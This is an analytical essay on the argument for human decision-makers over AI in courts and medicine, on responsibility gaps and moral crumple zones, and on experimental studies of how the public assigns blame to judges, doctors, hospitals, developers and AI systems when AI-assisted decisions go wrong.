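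That defence has limits. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) describes a study of American asylum cases allocated to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Reasonable differences of judgement can hardly explain a gap that wide. Using the same software for every case would give identical applicants the same answer, although it could repeat the same mistake each time.

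The accuracy objection does not refute Susienka's argument, because she allows that AI may sometimes be the best option, all things considered, and asks only that people recognise what they lose by using it. But the objection does show that having a human decide can put defendants at greater risk. In the example, a defendant who would commit no crime has a 25% chance of needless detention with a judge and 20% with software. Some defendants might accept the extra five percentage points of risk to have a human decide. Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who found that the offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even knowing that the human might make more errors. They might feel differently if the gap were 20 points, and Susienka gives no rule for how large a gap is too large.

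### What Huq and Tasioulas conclude

Susienka wrongly names Huq, along with Tasioulas, as an advocate of a right to a human decision. Huq rejects such a right as a general principle.

Huq points out that people always play some part in an automated decision, because they choose the data and design the program. A right to a human decision must therefore mean a right to human judgement after the software has classified a person. He considers four grounds for this right: accuracy, the person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to reason properly about individuals, and wider effects on society. He finds that none supports a general right.

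His most difficult case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. Huq accepts that the review helped Taylor, but he argues that giving everyone a right to such a review could create more errors than it removes. The outcome depends on the quantities in the inequality above. If reviewers mostly act when someone like Taylor brings new information, they could correct many errors and overturn few correct decisions. Huq's objection is therefore much stronger against routine second-guessing than against appeals based on new facts.

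He also doubts that a human decision-maker always shows more respect. A welfare applicant may find it humiliating to explain her life to a powerful stranger who might dislike her, and may prefer a machine that does not judge her in that way. He suspects that the demand for a human could be little more than an aesthetic preference that the next generation may not share. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) likewise suggests that public opinion may shift towards AI decisions over time.

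Huq thinks software needs enough past data and a measurable outcome to predict. He considers it unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, which excludes much of what courts settle at trial, but he counts the predictive parts of bail and sentencing among the tasks it could take over. For those tasks, he tentatively proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one that avoids flawed training data and meets common industry standards.

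Tasioulas reaches a different conclusion, and the 2022 essay that Susienka cites does not set out a right in those terms. It contrasts cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. Accuracy may be all that matters in a diagnosis, and patients may not care whether a human or a program makes it. But using an AI judge for sentencing would sacrifice something important, even if its sentences were less biased.

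In his 2024 chapter, Tasioulas considers AI that replaces appeal judges, and argues that three things would be missing even if every ruling agreed with the law. The first is explainability: the losing side deserves the legal reasons that actually produced the ruling, and the reasons software gives afterwards may have had no influence on it. The second is answerability: a judge can commit herself to the law and take responsibility for her decision. The third is reciprocity: judge and citizen both use their reason to follow the same law. Tasioulas admits that real judges often fall short, but thinks there is value in the possibility that they will not.

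Tasioulas also concedes that these points do not make an overall case against AI judges, because gains in speed and consistency count too, and he would weigh each proposal separately. He is nevertheless sympathetic to a legal right to a human decision. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* gives this right as an example of the new human rights he is developing for an age of AI. Judges also seem to want to keep making these decisions. Stern (2024), an appeal judge in New South Wales, reports in *Commentary on John Tasioulas* a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI should not replace judicial decisions, at least for now.

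Tasioulas's three values do not depend on how much is at stake, so they apply to a dispute over a fence as well as to a murder appeal. Similarly, Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, treats judging as a human practice of responsible judgement when discussing construction disputes, which are usually about money. These arguments explain why a court should have human judges, but Susienka's argument is needed to explain why a life sentence calls for a human more urgently than a building contract does.

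She and Tasioulas disagree about doctors less than they first seem to. His example is a diagnosis, while hers are a treatment plan and a refusal to fund treatment. Whether a scan shows a tumour is a factual question, but whether a frail patient should have surgery also depends on what the patient values and what risks they will accept. A patient could reasonably want the most accurate reader for their scan, human or not, and a doctor to make the decision that follows.

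### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

Another argument for a human decider concerns who is to blame when a decision is wrong. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" to describe a problem with machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. He argued that neither the maker nor the operator can fully predict or control what such a machine will do, so it may be unfair to blame anyone for the harm it causes.

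Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers could not foresee the choice, the commanding officer did not make it, and it makes no sense to punish the aircraft. Sparrow held that war is permissible only if someone can be held responsible for such deaths, and concluded that armies should not use these weapons.

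Ezio Di Nucci, a philosopher who has written on control and delegation, takes the opposing view that whoever delegates a task keeps responsibility for it. This view fits several of the clinical failures already described. A hospital that installs a sepsis model without testing it on its own patients makes a poor choice, as did the developers who used cost as a measure of illness. The hospital and the developers can deserve blame for their policies without having foreseen each resulting error.

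The reply works less well for a careful delegator. Suppose a hospital tests its mammogram software thoroughly and monitors the results, but the software still misses a tumour that any competent radiologist would have seen. The hospital may owe compensation and an explanation, but it has done nothing blameworthy, whereas a radiologist who made the same error would have been to blame. Harm without blame is sometimes normal in medicine, because even a careful doctor can miss a barely visible tumour. The gap is troubling when delegation turns a blameworthy error into a blameless one. Even then, patients might accept the gap if the software misses fewer tumours overall.

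Tasioulas accepts that people remain answerable for adopting a system, but he considers this a different kind of answerability. A ministry that introduces sentencing software answers to the public for the scheme as a whole, whereas a judge answers to an individual defendant for the sentence imposed.

Having a person sign every output may not solve the problem, because that person can end up taking the blame for the system's failures. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand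 in such conditions, lost control of the aircraft. Much of the blame went to them, although the automation had left them badly placed to cope.

Someone who oversees a decision in name only therefore gives the public a person to blame without making the blame fair. Susienka quotes a 2019 Council of Europe report by Karen Yeung that makes this point about people who supervise AI. Susienka adds that reviewers face psychological and institutional pressure to accept the software's recommendations, so their approval may not secure the respect she is concerned with either.

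### What a reviewer needs before blame is fair

Porter and colleagues' conditions of control and foresight imply four requirements for a human reviewer. To foresee an error, the reviewer needs *information* that could reveal it, including the software's known weaknesses, and the *competence* to interpret that information. To prevent the error, the reviewer needs *time* to examine the case and the *authority to reject* the output without a penalty that would deter a reasonable person.

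All four requirements are necessary. An expert with unlimited time cannot correct an output if her employer forbids her to change it, and the authority to change it does not help if she cannot see the evidence. The requirements concern the reviewer's opportunity to check the output, so a doctor who had ten minutes but used ten seconds cannot blame a lack of time. An institution that withholds any of the four deserves the blame for errors the reviewer could otherwise have caught.

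Laws that require human review often leave these details open. The European Union's data protection law lets people contest some fully automated decisions, but Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes that no guidance exists on how to judge the quality of the review. Nevada's plan for unemployment benefits shows why the quality of review matters. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), AI would read the hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would sign or revise. The stated aim was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. The referee would have authority to disagree, but could hardly read a long transcript in that time. If a claimant wrongly lost her benefits because of something on page 40, it would be unfair to put all the blame on the referee.

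For judges, the answer depends on what the software does. Judge Wingate could have checked a citation because he had legal training, access to the case law, and full control over what his order said and when it went out. Blaming him is fair, even though a clerk used the AI tool. A judge with a COMPAS score is in a weaker position. She can reject the score and read the rest of the defendant's file, but the formula is secret and few judges have the training to evaluate it. If she has 100 cases in a four-hour morning, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. She deserves blame if she ignores obvious evidence that the score is wrong, such as another person's convictions in the file, but the developer and the officials who chose the tool, not the judge, are responsible for a hidden flaw in the formula.

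A radiologist who reads a scan alongside software is usually better placed than that judge, because she can look for the tumour herself without knowing how the software works. If she has the usual time for an image and is free to disagree with the software, it is fair to blame her for missing an obvious tumour, whatever label the software gave it. That changes if her hospital halves the reading time or demands a written defence each time she disagrees. It may also change slowly if she reads so few images unaided that her skill declines, a risk that Tasioulas raises for judges. If software like Vara's reports a scan as normal without any radiologist seeing it, responsibility for a missed tumour lies with the people who decided which images the software could clear on its own.

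## Whom do people blame when an AI-assisted court decision is wrong?

Whether a judge deserves blame for following a flawed risk score depends on what she could have known and what she could have done about it. Members of the public may instead think that relying on software excuses her, or that it makes her conduct worse. Experiments on AI in court offer some support for both views, partly because the researchers asked about people in different roles.

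### Blame for the software

In 2021, before chatbots had made AI familiar to most people, Lima and colleagues tested whether people judge an AI program differently from a human who does the same job. They recruited 400 Americans through the survey platform Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of two studies. In the two studies, 200 and 194 people passed the attention checks. In the advisor study, a junior judge made bail decisions and always followed the advice of either an AI program or a second human judge. In the decision-maker study, either the program or a human judge decided alone.

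Each participant read eight cases about real defendants, four with a human and four with AI. The cases covered every combination of bail decision (granted or denied) and outcome (the defendant reoffended within two years or did not). Participants rated statements about the advisor or decision-maker from −3 ("strongly disagree") to 3 ("strongly agree"). The table shows how much higher their ratings were for humans than for AI.

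| Statement | Advisors | Decision-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Has the authority | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Has the skills | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Has the task | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Should ensure a good result | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Should justify the advice or decision | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Caused the result | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Deserves blame | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Deserves praise | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Should pay compensation | 0.12 | −0.05 |

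The differences in the first four rows were statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce gaps that large. The same was true of justification for advisors and praise for decision-makers. The differences in causation, blame and compensation could easily be due to chance.

Participants saw humans as better qualified and more in charge, but blamed AI about as much as humans when the result was bad. This is odd because an agent with less skill and authority has less power to prevent harm and would seem to deserve less blame. Lima and colleagues' explanation is that participants saw AI and humans as similar causes of the harm. They draw on a theory by the psychologists Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, in which people first ask whether an agent caused a bad event. This explanation is incomplete because, in the same theory, people then ask whether an agent who did not intend the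 harm had a duty to prevent it and was able to, and participants rated AI lower on both.

Participants blamed AI and humans to a similar degree, but blame and compensation received the lowest ratings of all for both. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may expect the court or the government to compensate victims, or may not expect anyone to, since at least 21 American states paid nothing to people they had wrongly imprisoned.

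The agent's decision affected blame more than whether the agent was human. Participants blamed advisors 0.88 points more for recommending bail than for recommending jail, and the gap for decision-makers was 1.13 points. This comparison is rough because the decision and the defendant's later conduct also determined whether participants saw a statement about blame or one about praise.

The samples were younger and better educated than the American public, and nearly 60% of participants called themselves liberal, compared with about a third of the population. A more serious limitation is that participants in the advisor study rated only the advisor, not the judge who had followed the advice, so the study can't show whether blaming the program reduced the blame placed on the judge.

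### When a judge follows or overrides the advice

The law professor Harry Surden has argued that judges have a reason to follow risk scores they doubt. If a judge releases a high-scoring defendant who then commits a crime, critics can cite the score she ignored. If she follows a score that turns out to be wrong, she can cite it in her defence. In a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, Albright found that a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. She suspects that judges expect people to put part of the blame on the recommendation.

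Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the public would excuse such a judge. Participants read about a repeat drunk driver whom a judge put on probation instead of sending to prison. The driver later caused another drunk-driving crash and killed a pedestrian. In one version, the judge decided without advice. In the others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended either probation, which the judge accepted, or prison, which the judge rejected. Participants then rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10.

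The first experiment combined two samples chosen to resemble the American population. One was from the survey company Lucid, where 923 of 1,500 respondents passed the attention checks, and the other was a University of Chicago panel of 1,842 people. Participants blamed a judge who followed the algorithm about 0.8 points more (9% of the scale) than a judge who decided alone, and they blamed a judge who overrode it half a point more (about 6%). Participants also blamed the algorithm when it had wrongly recommended probation, but did not blame the judge any less as a result.

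Advice from an algorithm and advice from a probation officer raised blame of the judge by similar amounts, so a general dislike of algorithms is unlikely to explain the effect. Republicans blamed the judge somewhat more than other participants did when she had advice from an algorithm, whether or not she followed it. Age, education, race and gender made no clear difference to the results.

All these effects were small (Cohen's *d* from 0.16 to 0.28), and participants were no less willing to vote for a judge who had used the algorithm. In a second experiment in March 2022, 1,423 people read one of three versions, in which the judge decided alone, followed the algorithm or overrode it. The differences were in the same direction but smaller and no longer statistically significant. The evidence that following an algorithm increases a judge's blame is therefore weak, but the evidence against Surden's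 prediction is stronger, because if following the algorithm protected judges much, there should have been some sign of it in at least one of the three samples.

The averages also concealed that blame for judges who overrode an algorithm depended on how much participants trusted experts. Ozer and colleagues measured this trust by asking how much participants distrusted seven kinds of experts, though the paper's abstract refers to trust in "elites". When the judge had rejected the algorithm's advice, the most trusting participants assigned about 33% more blame than the least trusting. Trust made almost no difference when the judge decided alone. This may be because people who trust experts see rejecting the advice as reckless, while those who distrust them see it as part of a judge's job. Only a minority of participants trusted experts enough to blame a judge who overrode the algorithm more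 than one who had no advice.

Participants who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to say that she should have relied more on her own judgement, and those who thought so blamed her more. Ozer and colleagues estimate that this view explains about 66% of the effect of following the algorithm on blame. Participants stressed in their comments that judges must decide for themselves because "they hold the office".

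That is a large share of a very small effect, because it amounts to only about 0.15 points on the 1 to 10 scale. The estimate also assumes that nothing else explains both the view and the blame, and Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is not very robust. Participants may also reason in the other direction, first blaming the judge for a death and then concluding that she should have thought harder.

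Participants in the experiment read only about a defendant who was wrongly released, never about a judge who followed a high risk score and jailed someone needlessly. Lima and colleagues' results suggest that people may assign less blame for that second error. Every version also ended in the same death, so the results don't show how people would assign blame if the stakes were lower. Lucid matched its respondents to the population, but only about 40% of those who began the second experiment passed its attention check, and people who read surveys carefully may differ from those who don't.

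### When the software does more of the work

The judge in Ozer and colleagues' vignettes always made the final decision. Liu and Li instead reduced the reviewer's role in steps from assessing the evidence with a search tool, to checking an AI recommendation, to confirming an analysis that the AI had mostly done. Participants rated responsibility, the reviewer's control and their own trust in the AI, each from 1 to 7.

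| Average rating | Low AI | Moderate AI | High AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's responsibility | 5.56 | 4.44 | 3.87 |
| AI's responsibility | 1.99 | 3.22 | 4.76 |
| Reviewer's control | 5.07 | 3.94 | 3.32 |
| Trust in the AI | 3.15 | 3.52 | 3.73 |

About two thirds of the drop in the reviewer's responsibility rating came between the low and moderate versions, even though the reviewer in the moderate version could inspect the evidence and reject the recommendation. Participants rated the AI as more responsible than the reviewer only in the high version. Even there, the reviewer's average rating was 3.87, close to the midpoint of 4, so participants as a group neither excused the reviewer nor clearly held them responsible. Participants also trusted the AI more when it had done more of the work, even though the decision was bad.

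The moderate version is closest to Ozer and colleagues' vignettes, because in both a human receives a recommendation and is free to reject it. But the reviewer's responsibility rating fell by more than a point in Liu and Li's study, while the judge's did not fall in Ozer and colleagues'. The measures differ, since Liu and Li averaged blame with other kinds of responsibility. The two groups of participants may also have had different ideas of how free a reviewer is in practice to depart from the advice.

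Another possible reason is that Liu and Li's versions differ in who seems to have made the mistake. In the low version, the human weighed the evidence and so made the error. In the high version, the AI did most of the analysis, and the human only failed to catch its error. People who blame someone more for making an error than for missing one would produce this pattern whatever they thought of AI. They might also blame a judge less if a law clerk had done the analysis. Liu and Li did not test a version with a human assistant, so their results cannot rule this out.

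The AI's role, the reviewer's authority and the chance to intervene also changed together. To separate their effects, researchers would need versions that combine them differently. In one, the AI could do most of the analysis, but the reviewer would have the full file, an afternoon to review it and the authority to start again. In another, the reviewer could do the analysis but have no power to depart from the AI's recommendation. Even with only two levels of each feature, testing every combination would take eight versions (2 × 2 × 2).

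Whether the public's judgement is fair depends on why participants excused the reviewer. They had a good reason if it was because the reviewer had little chance to intervene. But if it was merely because the AI had a large role, a court could make its judges look less responsible by buying more capable software, even if they had just as much time and power to correct it.

The control ratings in the table don't settle the question. The vignettes told participants whether the reviewer could inspect, revise or reject the AI's work, and the control questions then asked about much the same things. Participants who rated the reviewer's control as low may only have been repeating what they had read. Liu and Li therefore treat their analysis of control as exploratory.

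They recruited a narrow sample of adults from a single unnamed city, most of whom had a university education. They began with 318 people and kept 300, with 100 for each version, but they do not know why the other 18 dropped out or whether those people had already read a vignette. They also have no record of the survey platform, the dates, the language of the questionnaire or the exact method of random assignment, and they found no sign that they had registered their plan in advance.

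Losing 18 people could distort the comparison if most of them had read the same version. In the worst case, all 18 read the low version and gave the reviewer a responsibility rating of 1. The average for that version would then fall from 5.56 to about 4.86, still a full point above the average for the high version, so the missing participants can't explain the whole result. The lost records raise a bigger concern about how carefully Liu and Li ran the study, because outsiders cannot check how they assigned people to versions.

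### Accepting an AI judge

Whether a court may use an AI judge is a different question from who is responsible when it gets a case wrong, so people who object to AI judges won't necessarily blame them more for errors. In *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, Schenk (2025) asked 793 students at two Swiss universities only whether using AI was permissible. The students read vignettes in which an AI decides, without any human involvement, whether to convict someone of an assault that caused minor injuries. The vignettes varied whether the AI always reached the same decision on the same facts, and whether it could empathise with the accused and the victim. Most students rated all four combinations from 1 to 5.

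Consistency raised the average rating by 0.26 points and empathy by 0.45. The effect of empathy was nearly twice as large among students who highly valued their relationships and helping others as among those who placed a low value on them. This fits Susienka's argument that a judge should understand what a decision means to the person it affects. But Schenk simply told the students that the AI was empathetic, and they might not believe such a claim in a real court.

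No error occurs in these vignettes, and Schenk asked nothing about blame. A student who rejects AI judges altogether might blame a wrongful conviction on the ministry that installed one, while another who accepts them might still want to hold the AI responsible for its mistakes. Similarly, Lima and colleagues' participants thought AI had much less authority over bail than a human but blamed it about as much. Polls on whether courts should use AI judges are therefore a poor guide to whom people would blame when those judges make errors.

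*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* reports two Japanese experiments from 2025 on how readily people follow an AI's advice. In each, more than 1,700 participants chose sentences in fictional murder cases after learning what a judge or an AI had decided. The researchers expected people to defer more to the judge when there were mitigating circumstances, but found no such difference. In the second experiment, mitigating circumstances affected the sentences, but whether a judge or an AI had recommended prison did not. Similarly, Ozer and colleagues found that how much people blamed a judge did not depend on whether the advice came from an algorithm or a probation officer, although deferring to advice is not the same as excusing someone who follows it.

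### What the court experiments agree on

None of these experiments involved invented citations, the error behind the Mississippi and Georgia cases. The judge in Ozer and colleagues' experiment could not have known that the driver would kill someone, but Judge Wingate could have looked up the Cousins case in a few minutes. People might well be less forgiving of an error that was so easy to catch.

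The studies by Lima and colleagues and by Liu and Li also gave participants no way to blame the company that built the software or the court that adopted it. In the Romanian dentistry survey, about half of respondents held the developer responsible for a wrong diagnosis. When participants in the two court studies held "the AI" responsible, they may therefore have partly meant the company or the court.

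Despite these gaps, participants in all three experiments that measured responsibility were willing to assign some of it to software. How much they assigned depended on the software's role. In the version of Liu and Li's experiment where the AI only searched and organised documents, participants mostly disagreed that it was responsible.

Liu and Li, and Ozer and colleagues, also asked about the human, and both found that participants did not blame the software alone. The reviewer's responsibility fell sharply in one experiment, while the judge's blame did not fall in the other. A judge who keeps the final say therefore has little reason to expect a risk score to protect her from public criticism.

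People's readiness to blame a human doesn't close the responsibility gap, because they may blame a judge who had no real chance to prevent the error, making her a "moral crumple zone".

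## Whom do people blame when AI-assisted care harms a patient?

In studies of medical errors, people could assign blame to more parties than in the court experiments. They usually blame the treating doctor most, but they also hold hospitals and developers responsible, and to a lesser extent the AI itself. How the doctor worked with the software affects how harshly people judge both the doctor and the hospital.

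### The hospital

People judge a hospital more harshly when AI had a part in an injury than when a doctor acted alone. Choi, Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*. Adverse events are injuries caused by medical care rather than by the patient's disease. In the first experiment, 299 people, 282 of them in the United Kingdom, read about an event that involved an AI system alone, a doctor working with AI, or a doctor alone. They then rated the hospital's responsibility and how likely they would be to complain or take legal action.

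| Average rating | AI alone | Doctor with AI | Doctor alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's responsibility | 5.80 | 5.10 | 4.67 |
| Likelihood of a complaint | 5.88 | 5.11 | 4.57 |
| Likelihood of legal action | 5.46 | 4.82 | 4.23 |

The responsibility gap between AI alone and a doctor alone is about 0.7 standard deviations, a medium to large effect. The evidence that adding AI to a doctor's work makes things worse for the hospital is weaker. The gap between a doctor using AI and a doctor alone is less than half as large, and in each of the three rows, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 4 or 5 times in 100.

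The second experiment had 602 participants, mostly from the United Kingdom and the United States, and tested three ways for a doctor to work with AI. Cambridge Judge Business School, where Kim teaches, describes them as follows. In *autonomous* collaboration, the AI does the main task and the doctor has a limited oversight role. In *sequential* collaboration, the AI produces an output, which the doctor then reviews or builds on. In *interactive* collaboration, the doctor makes an independent assessment and works the AI's input into it.

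| Arrangement | Hospital's responsibility | Complaint | Legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

With interactive collaboration, participants held the hospital about as responsible as when a doctor had acted alone, and they were less likely to complain than when AI had acted alone. Their likelihood of taking legal action also fell, from 4.62 to 4.09, but this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068), so it is unclear whether such collaboration would prevent any lawsuits.

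Having a doctor review the AI's output afterwards (sequential collaboration) did little to reduce blame on the hospital. The hospital's blame ratings were not reliably different from those for AI alone, and they were clearly higher than those for a doctor alone. Many hospitals that promise a "human in the loop" offer this kind of review.

Choi and colleagues asked participants only about the hospital, so the interactive result has two possible explanations. Participants may have thought the hospital had organised the work well and less blame was due overall, or they may have shifted the blame to a doctor who now looked like the real decision-maker. The hospital's low ratings when a doctor worked alone fit the second explanation, because an injury is just as serious without AI, and participants presumably blamed somebody for it. If the second explanation is right, a hospital could protect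 its reputation at its doctors' expense.

Hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's report on the research. But participants were reacting to a written description, and a hospital could write "our doctors work closely with AI" even if they checked its output for only ten seconds.

### The doctor who follows or rejects the advice

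Lawyers had warned that doctors would risk a malpractice claim by following AI advice that departs from standard care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested whether potential jurors agree. In March 2020, they had American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely uses an AI program to recommend doses of chemotherapy. The program advised either the standard dose (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

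In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with new American participants, German members of the public and doctors from four German university hospitals. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The table arranges the results by the dose the patient received.

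| Dose given | AI's advice | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | The other dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | The other dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as "60.07", an obvious slip on a 7-point scale.)

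In the 2020 results, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the patient received, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points whether or not the AI had advised it. American participants therefore gave the AI's advice almost twice as much weight as medical custom. A doctor can follow both when the AI advises the standard dose, but must go against one when it advises a nonstandard dose, and rejecting the advice then brings no protection. The lawyers' warning therefore looks mistaken, at least for an AI that the hospital already uses routinely.

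The later study found an effect in the same direction, but a much smaller one. Among Americans, agreement with the AI made a difference of only 0.42 points in 2023, and the penalty for rejecting advice to give the standard dose fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. Attitudes may have changed, but the survey company and some of the instructions were also different. Tacconelli and colleagues asked participants to imagine themselves as jurors in a lawsuit and told them that the treatment had undoubtedly caused the harm. The replication isn't independent, since all three researchers behind the 2021 paper took part in it. It came out in September 2026, but its data are about three years old.

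The German doctors were more lenient than either public and rated accepting the nonstandard dose as highly as accepting the standard one. The analysis included only 248 of these doctors, all from academic hospitals, where unusual treatments may seem less alarming.

Both studies excluded many people for failing comprehension or attention checks, about a third of those who finished in 2020 and nearly half of the Americans who took part in 2023. More importantly, every doctor in both studies had AI advice, so the results show how a doctor with advice can look more reasonable, but not whether a doctor would be safer without it.

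*Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine* (Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues, 2024), a study in Germany, found that whether a doctor followed or rejected advice made almost no difference to how responsible people considered the doctor. The 1,653 participants read about Maria, whose doctor examines an image of her breast with advice from either an AI system or a human colleague. The 16 versions of the story varied the type of adviser, whether the adviser reported a tumour, whether the advice was right, and whether the doctor followed it. Participants rated the moral responsibility of each person involved for the result from 0 ("no responsibility") to 6 ("full responsibility"). They considered the doctor mainly responsible, and to a similar degree, whether the doctor had followed wrong AI advice or overruled correct AI advice.

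This conflicts with the chemotherapy results less than it seems to. Tobia and colleagues asked whether the doctor had acted reasonably, whereas Krügel and colleagues asked who was morally responsible. A doctor can be fully responsible for a reasonable decision that turned out badly. The doctor's rating also averaged 5.22 out of 6 across all the versions with AI, which leaves little room for it to rise when the doctor makes a worse choice.

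### The radiologist who missed a brain bleed

An AI alert can make a doctor's mistake look worse, because it shows that the doctor was warned in time. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* (*Nature Health*, 2026), Bernstein, Sheppard, Bruno and colleagues asked 282 adults to judge such a case. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Doctors want to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves blood clots, but it would worsen any bleeding in the brain, so a radiologist must first check a CT scan. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. The patient gets the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

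In the single-read version, the radiologist interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the double-read version, the radiologist interpreted it first without AI and then with the AI's result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the researchers told participants that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in the circumstances. Participants then answered yes or no to whether the radiologist in the case had done so.

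Of the 142 people who read the single-read version, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) who read the double-read version. The difference of about 22 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance, but with samples this small the true difference could plausibly be from 11 to 33 points.

AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that people were kinder to the radiologist who made the same error twice because a single read may look like passive deference to the AI. This is hard to believe, because the radiologist rejected the AI's warning in both versions. Participants more likely saw the extra reading as a sign of effort, or thought that a radiologist who had already studied the scan had better grounds for disagreeing. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations, because the double-read radiologist both looked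 twice and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result. A third version, in which the radiologist looks twice but sees the AI's result before both readings, would help distinguish them.

The same team used the case in an earlier experiment, published in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that half of the participants sided with the patient when the AI also missed the bleed. That share fell to a third when the researchers gave participants the AI's *false omission rate*, the proportion of its "normal" results that are wrong. AJMC reports that the double-read figure in the new study was nearly the same as the earlier figure for a radiologist who had no AI. A second reading may therefore remove most of the extra blame for contradicting a correct AI, although this inference rests on comparing two experiments with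 different participants.

Error rates matter because participants know how the case ended and the radiologist did not. Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 emergency patients, of whom 50 have a bleed. Its software flags 45 of those 50, but also 95 of the 950 patients without one. Only 45 of the 140 flags are right, so a radiologist who dismissed every flag without looking at the scan would be correct about two times in three. Only 5 of the 860 "normal" results are wrong, a false omission rate of 0.6%. Participants who hear only that the AI flagged the scan may think the radiologist recklessly ignored a reliable warning. If they also know that most flags are false, they may see an ordinary judgement that turned out to be wrong.

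Blaming the radiologist more for contradicting a correct flag is partly reasonable, since the flag gave her information and a reason to look again. But Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, fears that radiologists learn from the public's reaction never to disagree with the AI. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, he says that patients then go through unnecessary follow-up scans and tests. In the example above, a radiologist who accepted every flag would send 95 healthy people for further tests, or delay a drug that some of them urgently needed.

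### Developers and the AI itself

When people can assign responsibility to several parties, they hold developers responsible, though less than the doctor. Respondents to the Romanian dentistry survey held the clinician most responsible, the developer second and the institution least. But participants in the study by Krügel and colleagues held the hospital more responsible than the developer. The table shows their average responses across correct and incorrect diagnoses.

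| Who is rated | Adviser is an AI | Adviser is a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Treating doctor | 5.22 | 5.02 |
| Hospital management | 3.10 | 2.70 |
| AI's developers, or colleague's instructors | 2.63 | 1.86 |
| The adviser | 1.78 | 3.49 |

Hospitals may come last in the dental survey because many dentists work in small practices, where the institution and the clinician can be the same person. The two studies also asked different questions. A respondent who thinks the hospital is slightly responsible can say so on a scale from 0 to 6, but might not tick the box for it in a survey.

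German participants gave the AI about half as much responsibility as they gave a colleague in the same role. In the bail experiment by Lima and colleagues, American participants blamed an AI adviser about as much as a human one. The results may differ because only the German participants could rate the developers and the hospital separately. This remains a guess, since the studies also differed in country, setting and wording.

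Krügel and colleagues go further, concluding that some responsibility "evaporates" when AI replaces the colleague. For wrong diagnoses, the humans' responsibility ratings added up to 13.70 with AI and 15.77 with a colleague. Including the AI's own rating raised the first total to 15.56, almost the same as the second. They argue that if software cannot really be responsible, the responsibility people assign to it is lost.

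The summed responsibility ratings are misleading because they include one fewer human when the adviser is an AI. For a wrong diagnosis, participants rated the colleague's responsibility at 4.66 when the doctor followed the colleague's bad advice and 2.02 when the doctor overruled good advice, an average of about 3.3. The other five people's ratings totalled about 12.4, compared with 13.70 for their counterparts in the AI version. Participants therefore held the remaining humans somewhat more responsible, which offset part of the colleague's missing rating. These figures give no evidence that a doctor can pass responsibility to the software.

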